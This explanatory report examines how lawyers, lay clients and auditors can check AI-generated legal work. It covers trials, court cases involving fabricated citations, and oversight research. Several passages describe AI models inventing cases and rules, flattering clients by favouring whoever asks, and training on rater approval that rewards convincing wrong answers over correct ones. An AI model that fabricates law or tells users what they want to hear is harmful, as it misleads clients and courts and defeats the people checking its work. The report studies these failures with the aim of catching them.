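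Accuracy improved most where students had to search many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment. The assistant's quotation led them to the passage, so they could check the answer faster than they could have found it themselves. Overall accuracy barely changed on whether the amount requested matched the complaint, a question that takes little searching.

The trial may understate the benefit to the court. The students had a checklist and more than twice the time that court staff have, and even without AI they rejected more bad claims than the court had. But experienced staff may need less help than students new to the task, and people may become less careful after months with the assistant. The researchers are planning a year-long study in the court itself.

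### Four ways to divide the work

Nobody has compared the main ways of dividing legal work on the same task. The separate trials give some evidence on three of them.

| Division of work | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers, lawyer reviews | Default judgments in Los Angeles | Better and faster than students alone, about level with AI alone |
| Lawyer drafts, AI reviews | Last stage at Minnesota | Weak memos improved and strong ones got worse, with no comparison group |
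| Lawyer and AI do different subtasks | First three stages at Minnesota, and AI highlighting | Better memos after AI summarised the law; 30% less time with highlighting |
| AI takes easy cases, lawyer takes hard ones | None of these trials | Unknown |

All of these trials used law students in place of lawyers. Worledge and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues in which four software lawyers used an AI tool to check dataset licences, but the study measured time, not accuracy. The weakest students gained most from GPT-4, so experienced lawyers may gain less from AI. But experienced lawyers may also be better at catching its mistakes, so the student results could overstate or understate how much AI helps them.

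Having the AI answer first works best when the lawyer can check the answer quickly. Schwarcz wrote in *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (Insurance Thought Leadership, 2026) that reviewing and correcting AI work has often been slower than doing the work directly, or produced a worse result, especially for highly skilled lawyers. The dismissed worker's lawyer might let AI add up her lost wages, citing each payslip, but decide for himself whether £22,000 is enough.

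If the lawyer drafts first, he has to think about the case before he sees the AI's answer. The Minnesota students let Gemini revise their memos, but a lawyer could instead ask AI for a list of objections and make any changes himself. None of these trials tested this approach. Suppose 10% of his conclusions are wrong. The AI objects to 60% of those and to 10% of the correct ones, and he accepts 80% of the valid objections and 10% of the mistaken ones. His error rate then falls to 6.1%. Because he rejects most of the mistaken objections, he changes only 1% of his correct conclusions to wrong ones.

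Dividing a task lets the lawyer and the AI each do what they do best, which fits the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found. AI could put the worker's emails in date order and summarise the law while the lawyer interviews her and negotiates. But a mistake in one part can damage the next. If the AI leaves an important case out of its summary, the lawyer may base his advice on the wrong rule. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reported that Schwarcz recommends using AI only for narrow, well-defined parts of a project where the lawyer can assess the reasoning.

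Sending only hard cases to a lawyer would save the most money, and a regulated AI firm would probably work this way. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 clients have hard cases, and the AI is wrong in 3% of easy cases and 25% of hard ones, while a lawyer is wrong in 10% of hard ones. The AI alone would give 52 clients wrong advice. Sending every hard case to the lawyer would reduce that to 37, and the lawyer would handle only a tenth of the cases.

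The firm has to recognise the hard cases first, and AI may do this badly. In the *LexPilot* experiments, models alerted users to missing essential facts less than 8% of the time. If the AI identified only eight of the 100 hard cases, about 51 clients would still get wrong advice. The firm could instead use fixed rules, such as sending the lawyer every client who has signed a settlement or whose deadline is less than a month away. The lawyer would see some easy cases unnecessarily, but the clients covered by these rules would not depend on the AI to notice that they needed him.

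## How a lawyer checks AI work, and how the check fails

A lawyer who reviews an AI-written memo has to check that each cited source exists, says what the memo claims, is still good law, and applies to the client's facts, and that the memo leaves out nothing important. The checks get harder in that order, and software helps much more with the early ones.

### Five checks, from easy to hard

To check that a case exists, the lawyer has to look it up somewhere other than the AI that supplied it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side questioned them, they filed copies that ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, as Damien Charlotin records in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his database of court decisions on AI fabrications.

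Better models have not made this check unnecessary. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft the same 92 legal documents. About 25% of the citations from the early models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best model of 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors are independent, a memo with 12 citations has a 14% chance of containing a false one at the 2024 rate and a 56% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. OpenAI has since released newer models, and the prompts imitated court filings that had already gone wrong, so the rate for ordinary memos today may be lower. But the newer models in the study cited more cases, and more obscure ones, which take longer to look up.

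The lawyer has to read a case to check that it says what the memo claims. Liu and colleagues tested whether software could do this instead. They planted errors in half of 1,000 excerpts from real briefs and added 300 AI-written summaries of what a case decided. Several models then checked the material by searching the web and CourtListener, a free database of American judgments, and GPT-5 found the most errors.

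| Error | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|
| Case does not exist, or its name and reference do not match | Over 80% |
| Quotation has altered words | 95% |
| Case does not support the claim | 83% |
| Page reference is wrong | 53% |
| Something important is missing | Not tested |

Page references were the hardest to check because the page numbers of many cases appear only in the paid databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. Only 41% of the passages GPT-5 flagged were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, working through Anthropic's Claude Code software, was right in 76% of its flags but found only 63% of the errors. About a quarter of the citations in the test were wrong. A careful lawyer's brief would contain far fewer errors, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. A lawyer can use such a tool to decide where to look first, but he still has to do the reading when it finds nothing.

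A real case that the memo quotes correctly may no longer be good law, because a higher court has overruled it or the legislature has changed the statute. The paid databases track these changes, so a lawyer who subscribes can check each case in minutes, but CourtListener does not track them.

Deciding whether a case applies to the client's facts takes judgement. A decision that awarded one warehouse worker a year's lost wages is little help to another who found a new job within a month. Software can compare the two cases, but only if someone has told it about the new job.

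Omissions are the hardest errors to spot. Suppose the dismissed worker reported a faulty forklift truck a week before she lost her job. A memo on unfair dismissal could be right in every sentence but not mention that she may have a separate claim for being dismissed because she reported a danger. The other four checks all start from something in the memo. To find an omission, the lawyer has to work out what a complete memo would contain, which is much of the research he wanted the AI to do. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that incomplete output was one of the three main failures New Jersey's public defenders found when they tried out LLMs.

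The lawyer can reduce the risk by listing the legal issues himself before he opens the memo. Suppose he lists eight, the memo covers ten, and six are on both lists, which makes 12 different issues. The memo covers six of his eight, or 75%. If it also covers 75% of all the issues in the case, there are about 13 (10/0.75), so roughly one is missing from both lists. The real number is probably higher, since the lawyer and the AI are both likely to miss an obscure issue.

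### Who catches false citations

On 10 October 2026, Charlotin's database listed 2,184 decisions, up from 1,455 on 17 May, an increase of about five a day. Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved self-represented litigants and 587 lawyers. Entries involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026.

These figures do not show how often AI-assisted filings contain fabrications, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. Only about a fifth of the American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. Large firms have filed fabrications, but in a sample of 114 cases involving American lawyers, Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, found that about 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers.

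The leading English decision is *R (Ayinde) v Haringey* (2025). Frederick Ayinde was suing a London council, and his barrister's written arguments cited five cases that did not exist. The council's lawyers tried to find them and could not. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the barrister accepted that she had been negligent but denied deliberately using AI for research, saying she might have unknowingly relied on AI answers to Google searches. The High Court found enough evidence to start contempt proceedings but decided not to. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, reports that the lawyers faced a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay for expense they have caused. The court also referred the barrister to the Bar Standards Board and Ayinde's solicitors to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). It heard the case together with one in which a solicitor had relied on research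 that his client had done with AI.

In April 2026 the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing fabricated citations and misquoted authorities in a New York bankruptcy case (Law360, *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*, 2026). The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, spotted the errors. Ten days after filing, Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to the judge and sent him a list of the mistakes. The firm admitted that it had not followed its own protocols (Bloomberg Law, *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations*, 2026). Its standard review had also missed the errors (Bar and Bench, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*).

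The UK firm Pinsent Masons gave a London court false text for an insolvency rule. In March 2026 the firm had asked the court to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to someone else. Judge Mark Mullen asked what power he had to release the practitioner from liability for companies in liquidation, a point on which the law is unclear. The firm replied by quoting a rule as giving him that power. Mullen (2026), in *Re an Office-Holder; Cork v Smith*, explains that he often consulted that part of the rules and was surprised never to have noticed it. He looked up the rule, which says something quite different, and then searched all the insolvency rules for the quoted words without finding them. Judges usually decide such applications without a hearing, in between other work, so a judge who knew the rules less well might have accepted the quotation.

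Pinsent Masons then wrote that the words were a "summary conclusion" drawn from several provisions, an explanation the judge found "impossible to accept" (Legal Cheek, 2026). A junior solicitor had used AI to draft both letters, according to Global Legal Post's *Judge admonishes Pinsent Masons over misleading letters drafted by junior lawyer*. The tool had repeatedly warned the solicitor to verify its answers (Legal Cheek, 2026). The judge also criticised a partner and another solicitor for not checking the junior's work, according to *Judge lambasts two-time artificial intelligence misuse by global firm Pinsent Masons* (So, 2026). The judge publicly admonished the firm but did not begin contempt proceedings. The firm reported itself to the SRA, and its clients moved to other solicitors.

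All these mistakes reached someone with the skill to notice them and a reason to look. Opponents gain by discrediting the cases the other side cites, and judges have to justify their orders. Advice that stays between lawyer and client has no such reader. Suppose the dismissed worker's lawyer relied on an invented rule to tell her that no tribunal could award more than £20,000. She would accept the £22,000 and her employer would be happy to pay it, so nobody would look up the rule.

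Official figures have the same gap. The SRA received 42 reports of AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette. The SRA mentions learning of false AI output from senior judges and from solicitors who reported themselves, but not from clients.

### What the professional rules require

The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice published on 17 August, tells solicitors that they remain accountable for their work however they prepare it. They should be sure that every case they cite to a court is genuine and relevant and supports their argument. Relying on AI output is no defence. Supervisors can be in breach of the rules if a junior's false citations reach a court without adequate review. Solicitors must also keep client information out of AI tools that lack proper safeguards. Anyone who fails to take proper account of the notice risks disciplinary action.

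The notice sets standards but does not explain how to check AI work. Its detailed requirements on citations concern material for courts, which opponents and judges already check. For private advice, it relies on the general duties to provide a competent service and supervise staff. The nearest rule on omissions requires solicitors to tell the court about relevant cases they know of, so it does not cover a case that the AI left out and the solicitor does not know about. In October 2026 the Law Society likewise said that solicitors must maintain their competence and are accountable when they use AI, as Law360 reported in *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*.

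The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties of competence, confidentiality, communication and candour to AI, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, and he can check less if earlier testing gives him a reasonable basis for relying on the tool. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer who cannot run such tests must either check everything or take a significant risk. It adds that a model's performance can change under the same name.

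The test would also have to be large. If a lawyer checks 100 of a tool's citations and finds none false, the tool's rate of false citations could still plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, a memo with 12 citations would have a 31% chance of containing at least one false citation. To be confident that this chance was below 5%, the lawyer would need to check about 700 citations and find none false.

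Newer American rules and decisions focus on court filings. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires verification that authorities cited in filings exist and are cited accurately. Vaquill reports that in June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months over AI errors. The court said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first corrected the filing.

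### Whether checking uses up the time saved

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that AI is often worth little to lawyers because the time it saves comes with a matching need to check its output. He bases this mainly on lawyers' duty not to mislead the court.

Suppose a memo takes a lawyer five hours to research and write without AI, or half an hour to draft with it. The draft cites 12 cases, and the lawyer needs five minutes to look up each one and ten more to read the relevant passage. Checking that the cases are still good law and fit the client's facts, and looking for missing issues, takes another two hours.

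| Time spent checking | What the lawyer checks | Total with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The cases exist | 1.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 3 hours | They also say what the memo claims | 3.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 5 hours | All five things | 5.5 hours | −0.5 hours |

AI saves time here only if checking takes less than four and a half hours. On these figures, Yuvaraj is right about a lawyer who checks everything, and the large savings go to lawyers who stop checking early. But the AI-assisted memo that takes five and a half hours may be better than the five-hour memo written by hand, because both the lawyer and the AI have looked for issues, and a lawyer working alone can miss one.

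*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (Slaw, 2025) replies that lawyers have always checked drafts, including those by junior colleagues, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing. It objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long checking takes, but it gives no timings either. A reader responded in a comment that a lawyer can lose a lot of time looking for a case that does not exist, a problem that textbooks do not cause. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) applies the paradox mainly to core legal work, because low-stakes tasks need little checking.

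How long the check takes depends on how the AI presents its answer. If the memo quotes and links to the passage it relies on in each case, the lawyer might need only four minutes per case instead of 15. He could then look up and read all 12 in 48 minutes, and the full check would take two hours and 48 minutes. With half an hour for drafting, the memo would take about 3.3 hours, a third less than by hand.

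The default judgments trial in Los Angeles supports this reply, since students were faster and more accurate with an assistant that quoted the court file. But the students worked from a fixed list of requirements, so they never had to look for a missing issue. Quotations and links don't shorten that search, and they can mislead a lawyer who reads only the quoted lines and misses an exception in the next paragraph.

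A full check can still be worth its cost. At £150 an hour, checking the dismissed worker's memo for five hours instead of one costs an extra £600. That is worthwhile if it reduces her chance of losing the £22,000 by more than about 2.7 percentage points, but a lawyer on a fixed fee bears the £600 himself.

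## How a client without legal training can check AI advice

A client who takes legal advice straight from a chatbot has to check it without a lawyer's training. Most people who write online about using AI for a legal problem don't mention checking the advice.

### What people do with the advice

Owens and colleagues collected posts from January 2023 to January 2026 on six Reddit forums, three about law and three about AI products. They kept 153 first-person accounts of using an LLM for a real legal problem, along with 5,341 comments. ChatGPT appeared in 90% of the accounts, and 77% of the users had an LLM draft letters or court documents.

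Only 17.3% of the accounts described an independent check, such as consulting another model, a professional or an authoritative source. In 9.8%, the user compared several models, and one user described making them "argue with each other". In 19.6%, the user posted the advice on Reddit for comment before acting on it.

The researchers sorted the comments by type but did not count how many errors the commenters caught. In the legal forums, 66% of comments discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 11% in the technology forums. But about 95% of the comments were in the technology forums, where a third were off topic and supporters outnumbered sceptics. The dismissed worker would therefore do better to post in a legal forum. Even there, she could not be sure that the people replying knew any law, and her employer could read the post.

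Some users did find errors. False law or citations came up in 13.1% of the accounts, and one person nearly failed to serve papers on a defendant after relying on a court address the AI had invented.

These accounts leave out everyone who used a chatbot and told nobody, and everyone who never found out that the advice was wrong. Some people may also have checked the advice without mentioning it, so the true share who check could be higher than 17.3%. People with good outcomes were probably more likely to post, since good outcomes outnumbered bad ones by at least ten to one. A good outcome also does not prove that the advice was right. One landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a lawyer-like letter, which may have worked because of how it looked.

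### Whether people can tell a chatbot from a lawyer

In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues tested how people react to legal advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers. They wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, based on real ones from a Reddit forum. GPT-4o answered all of them, and three British lawyers each answered the ones in their field. Each answer was about a paragraph long. People living in the UK then read nine answers from GPT-4o and nine from the lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on them.

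| Experiment | People | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, repeated | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |

When people did not know the source of the advice, they were more willing to act on ChatGPT's than on a lawyer's, by half a point in the first experiment and a quarter of a point in the repeat. When they knew the source, they were about equally willing to act on either.

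Another 110 people tried to tell which answers came from a lawyer. Given one answer from a lawyer and one from an AI, they would correctly identify the lawyer's 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether the advice was accurate, so they cannot say whether people were wrong to prefer ChatGPT's. But two of the published examples show what a reader could miss. One person asked about a ticket under "the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated that name as if the law existed, while the lawyer worked out which Act the ticket probably referred to. Another person's council had refused permission for a metal fence. ChatGPT advised complying with the council, but the lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits normally needs no permission.

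ChatGPT's answers were harder to read than the lawyers' and shorter, averaging 124 words against 170. Joshua Krook, one of the researchers, suggested that people may like the concise answers and the apparent sophistication of the language (Robbie, 2025, *People prefer AI for legal advice over lawyers, study finds*). The experiments did not test this explanation.

### Answers that sound right and agree with the client

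An answer can address the client's question directly and still be wrong. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 1,042 expert-reviewed questions to 15 models without internet access. They scored the written answers separately for relevance to the question and for correctness, measured by agreement with an expert's answer. Qwen 2.5 72B scored highest for relevance, at 0.82 out of 1, but only 0.34 for correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.76 for relevance and 0.45 for correctness. Models with higher relevance scores tended to have lower correctness scores, though with only 15 models this could be chance. Either way, a client cannot use relevance as a sign of correctness.

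A chatbot's agreement with the client is just as misleading. Axios' *AI legal advice is driving lawyers bananas* (February 2026) quotes Dave Jochnowitz, a partner at an American law firm, as saying that ChatGPT was telling clients "You got a killer case". Another lawyer told Axios that clients then do not believe him. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Legal Misinformation Is Hurting Injury and Bankruptcy Clients* (2025), the bankruptcy lawyer Julie Villalobos argued that chatbots draw on verdicts that made headlines, so injured people may overvalue their claims and reject fair offers. None of these lawyers gave figures. They also have a commercial reason to criticise a cheaper rival, and they never meet the clients whom a chatbot advised well.

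There is better evidence outside law, from a study of AI advice on personal relationships. The study, published in *Science* in March 2026, tested 11 leading AI systems and found that all of them were too agreeable, as Fortune (2026) reported. According to Stanford University (2026), people who received agreeable advice became more convinced that they were right, and still preferred the AI that gave it. A client may therefore be most satisfied with the advice that is least likely to correct her.

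Nobody seems to have measured how often AI flatters legal clients, but *DLawBench* gives some indication. Zhang and colleagues compared each model's memo with the simulated client's beliefs and the court's findings. GPT-5.5, the best model, collected 84% of the relevant facts but handled only 58% of them correctly in its memo. The researchers treat a gap like this as a sign that the model has adopted the client's version of events. Weak legal analysis could also cause it, so the gap doesn't show how often the model flatters clients. In one case about an online photo, the client gave evasive answers, and Kimi K2.6 filled in the missing facts in the client's favour. It treated the report accompanying the photo as fabricated, although the interview had not established that.

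### Confirming dates and forms on official pages

Deadlines, fees, forms and addresses are the easiest things for a client to confirm, because courts and government departments publish them. The Reddit user with the invented court address could have checked it on the court's website. The dismissed worker can look up how long she has to bring a claim, but she still has to know when that period began, which might be the day she received notice or her last day at work. If the deadline she works out differs from the AI's, she should treat the earlier one as correct until a lawyer or adviser confirms the date.

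No trial seems to have measured how many errors clients catch this way. The case for the check is that it takes minutes and one official page can settle the question.

Searching the internet more widely may do harm. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers written by GPT-4 and let them research the answers online. Afterwards, people were more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. A client who searches for "unfair dismissal large payout" will find examples of large payouts, but they will be of little use in judging her own case.

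### Asking for the other side's best argument

A client can ask the AI to argue for her opponent. Recchia and colleagues tested something similar in another experiment with 192 people. Each person discussed difficult two-option questions with GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right. On its own, the model answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half the people first read arguments it had written for both options.

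Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no clear advantage overall. The model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a loss of three percentage points in people's accuracy on its right answers would cancel a gain of nine points on its wrong ones.

Unlike the people in this experiment, a client knows the facts of her own case. Suppose the worker asks the AI to write her employer's reply, and the AI writes that she ignored two written warnings. She knows whether she received them, even if she cannot judge how much they matter in law. If she did receive them and had not mentioned them, the original advice was based on incomplete facts and she should ask again. She should give less weight to how persuasive the reply sounds, since an LLM can write a persuasive case for almost any position.

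### Asking without taking a side

A client can also hide which answer she hopes for. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models on 42,000 factual questions, adding a user's correct or incorrect opinion in 21 wordings. The opinions influenced every model, and their effect depended most on how confidently the user stated the opinion, whose opinion it was, and whether the user presented it as one the model shared.

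Their questions were not legal, but the lesson probably applies to legal questions too. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* recounts that the woman in the Nippon Life case allegedly asked ChatGPT whether her lawyer was gaslighting her, and it said yes. The dismissed worker could write that a worker claims £40,000 and her employer offers £22,000, set out the facts, and ask what each side should do, rather than ask whether £22,000 is an insult.

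She can also test the AI for flattery. In one conversation, she asks as the worker how likely she is to win. In a new one, with any memory of past conversations switched off, she poses as the employer, gives the same facts, and asks how likely the employer is to win. The two chances should add up to about 100%. If the AI gives the worker a 70% chance and the employer a 60% chance, it is favouring whoever asks.

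This could change her decision. A 70% chance of £40,000 is worth £28,000, which is more than the offer. If the employer has a 60% chance of winning, hers is only 40%, and a hearing is worth £16,000. Even if the two answers add up to 100%, both could be wrong, because hiding which side she is on does not supply the facts she left out or correct any mistakes the model makes about the law.

### Asking a second model

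A second opinion is most useful when the two advisers make different mistakes. Suppose two AI systems each get 10% of yes-or-no legal questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions (10% × 10%). If half of each system's errors are on questions the other also gets wrong, both are wrong on 5%.

The client can see only whether the two systems agree, not which answers are wrong, so she needs to know how often an answer is wrong when both systems give it.

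| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 | 900 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Systems disagree | 180 | 100 | 0 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% | 10% |

If the two systems share half their errors, agreement between them cuts her risk of a wrong answer from 10% to 5.6%. That is worth a few minutes' work, but it is a much smaller reduction than the drop to 1.2% she might expect from two independent advisers.

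The legal evidence suggests that models share many errors. On 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, Manrique and colleagues found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but a client would not know which model to believe. The vote may be a harsh test of comparing models, because it weighted weak and strong models equally. A few questions also referred to documents that the models had not received, which would make them all fail together.

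Some pairs of models are much better than others for checking one model's answer against another's. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 47% of the time in one pair and 2% in another. Models from different companies may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models tend to share more errors, so two of the best models may be less independent than two mediocre ones.

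The client can also cause both systems to make the same error. If she gives them the same one-sided account, neither will have the facts she left out, and their agreement will reflect her account as much as the law. She should also leave the first system's answer out of her question to the second, since Seo and colleagues' results suggest that the second may follow it.

When the models disagree on a question, the client should take it to a lawyer rather than pick the answer she prefers, because each system is wrong in half of the 100 disagreements in the table's middle column.

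### Paying a lawyer for a limited review

A client who cannot afford a lawyer for the whole case may be able to pay one for half an hour to review the AI's advice. No trial seems to have tested how well such short reviews protect clients. In the trials of lawyers' and students' work with AI, the reviewers had the case documents, which a client might not think to send.

The review has to be accurate enough to change her decision for the better. Suppose the worker thinks her case is equally likely to be strong, with a 70% chance of winning £40,000, or weak, with a 30% chance. Ignoring legal costs, a hearing is worth £20,000 on average, so without a review she should take the £22,000 offer. If a lawyer could tell her for certain whether her case was strong or weak, she would refuse it only when her case was strong. She would then expect £25,000 on average, so the review would be worth £3,000.

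The opinion of a lawyer who is right 80% of the time is still worth £1,400 to her. If he is right less than 62.5% of the time, his opinion is worth nothing, because even when he calls the case strong, she would get less on average from a hearing than from the offer. The same calculation applies to a second chatbot's opinion.

She can make a lawyer's short review more accurate by sending the employer's letter, her contract and a timeline, with one specific question. If she sends only the AI's answer, the lawyer can check its reasoning but not the facts it rests on. She might also choose a lawyer who will not handle the case afterwards, since he gains nothing by telling her to fight. She should ask before she becomes convinced by the chatbot's answer, because lawyers told Axios about clients who no longer believe them.

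### Research on people who supervise more capable AI

AI safety researchers study a similar problem, called scalable oversight: how a person can judge the work of a system with more expertise than she has. Much of their research concerns debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a person with less expertise judges which answer is right. The method works only if true arguments are generally more persuasive than false ones, for example because each side can expose the other's mistakes.

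Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, so a judge who always agreed with the adviser would be right only 50% of the time. As Recchia and colleagues describe it, a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, and so became less accurate. That is a reason to be wary of persuasive advisers, but most people consult a chatbot because it is usually right. If a chatbot is right 75% of the time, a client who always agrees with it will also be right 75% of the time, so a method of checking has to make the client right more often than that.

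Checking AI advice without legal training is surprisingly difficult. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The extra messages may not have caused the mistakes, since people may have asked more about the questions they found hardest. But some of the original success may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. A client who did the same could rely on her own knowledge for the facts of her case, but she would still be trusting the model on the law.

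A client could also ask a model to critique its own answer, though this may not help. Recchia and colleagues tested something similar in their online research experiment, where half the participants also received GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Seo and colleagues found that larger models were no better than smaller ones at recovering from their own errors.

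Critiques are also harder for a client to use than for a lawyer. Suppose an AI reaches 1,000 legal conclusions, 100 of them wrong, and critiques contain objections to 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones. A client who cannot tell good objections from bad might accept half of each kind. She would correct 30 errors and introduce 45, leaving 115 wrong conclusions. She would do better to use the objections to decide what to show a lawyer, because 40% of the conclusions with an objection are wrong, compared with about 5% of the rest.

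Developers commonly train a model to produce answers that people rate highly, which can make all these checks harder. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time, and raters approve 95% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 86%. Approval would rise to 90.5% if the model made half as many errors, or if it made just as many but its wrong answers were convincing enough for raters to approve 72.5% of them. Training on approval rewards both changes equally, unless the raters can find the errors.

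*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) cites earlier research in which this kind of training led models to put agreeing with users ahead of telling the truth. Recchia and colleagues did not train their model to win people over, so a model that was trained to do so might be harder to check than theirs.

None of these oversight experiments was designed to test legal advice. Bowman's factual questions came from MMLU, a general exam with a law section, but an exam question states all the facts that matter. A closer test would give people without legal training a realistic case file and AI advice with known errors, then measure whether each check led them to a better decision.

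## Auditing a legal service from outside

A regulator, funder or insurer can look at many clients' cases and pay experts to judge them. It can send in test clients with invented problems, compare providers' results, count complaints, or have experts read a random sample of files. Researchers in England and Wales once tried all four methods on the same group of legal aid providers.

### Lawyers and non-lawyers in English legal aid

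*Contesting Professionalism* (Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, 2003) studied 143 organisations that gave state-funded advice between 1997 and 1999, mainly on debt, housing, employment and welfare benefits. Of these, 100 were solicitors' practices and 43 were not-for-profit agencies staffed almost entirely by non-lawyers. Experienced solicitors read closed files and graded the work. The researchers also surveyed clients and sent in test clients.

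| Measure | Non-lawyers | Solicitors |
|---|---|---|
| Files graded below competence | 25% | 25% |
| Files graded better than competent | 41% | 24% |
| Clients who rated the service very good or excellent | 76% | 70% |
| Clients who rated it poor or very poor | 8% | 13% |
| Test clients who had trouble getting advice | 5 of 12 | 5 of 33 |
| Complainants unhappy with how the provider handled the complaint | 83% | 75% |

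The non-lawyers did more excellent work than the lawyers and no more bad work. They still did better after the researchers allowed for the extra time they spent, but each of their cases cost about £100 more, roughly double what the lawyers' cases cost. Their contracts paid for hours worked, which gave them a reason to take longer. The comparison was not a randomised trial, and the reviewers could see what kind of organisation had produced each file. Moorhead and colleagues conclude that specialising in an area of law matters more than being a lawyer.

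Clients' ratings and reviewers' grades favoured the same group, but the ratings were a poor guide to bad work. Reviewers failed 25% of solicitors' files, while only 13% of solicitors' clients rated the service poor or very poor. If the clients who replied were similar to those whose files were reviewed, about half or more of the clients with a failed file thought the service was at least fair. The study did not match clients to files, and only 28% of clients replied.

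The pilot also randomly assigned the solicitors to three payment methods. Quality was worst among those paid a fixed sum for a minimum number of cases, who gained by doing less on each case. This method was the closest of the three to competitive bidding on price.

### What twelve files can show

File review is now routine in legal aid, with more than 6,600 reviews since 2005. The Legal Aid Agency's *Independent Peer Review Process Document* (2026) sets out the procedure. A practitioner in the same area of law reads 12 randomly chosen closed files without knowing why the agency picked that provider. The reviewer grades what the lawyer found out, advised and did, then gives the provider an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5. The overall rating isn't an average of the grades, because good work for one client need not make up for bad work for another. A rating of 4 or 5 breaches the provider's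 contract and usually leads to a second review about six months later. In the worst cases the agency can end the contract.

A review takes up to 14 hours, including the report, or up to 70 minutes per file. Providers who fail have to pay for it. Legal Action Group's *Pat on the back or slap in the face* put the bill at around £1,400, or about £117 per file, under contract terms from 2017 and 2018.

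An auditor who checks 300 random files and finds no serious errors can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the provider's files contain one. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 files would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For a sample of *n* files with no serious errors, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, although this shortcut gives a slightly high figure for small samples.

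| Files read, with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Reviewer's time | Cost at £117 a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 14 hours | £1,400 |
| 60 | 5% | 70 hours | £7,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 350 hours | £35,000 |

The Legal Aid Agency cites research by government statisticians that gives at least 97.5% confidence that a rating based on 12 files reflects the provider's overall quality. That may be true of a broad rating, since poor supervision or thin advice should show up in many files. But if a provider makes a serious error in one case in ten, there is a 28% chance that a sample of 12 files will include none of those errors.

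These calculations also depend on reviewers noticing every serious error. If they notice only 70%, then finding none in 300 files supports an upper limit of about 1.4%, not 1%.

### When reviewers disagree

Sherr and Paterson report in *Professional Competence* that two reviewers marking the same Scottish file gave the same overall score about two-thirds of the time and agreed on whether it should pass in just over 85% of cases. The second figure is only slightly above what chance would produce. Scottish reviewers failed about 10% of files, and two people who each failed 10% at random would agree 82% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the double-marked files may have had a different failure rate.

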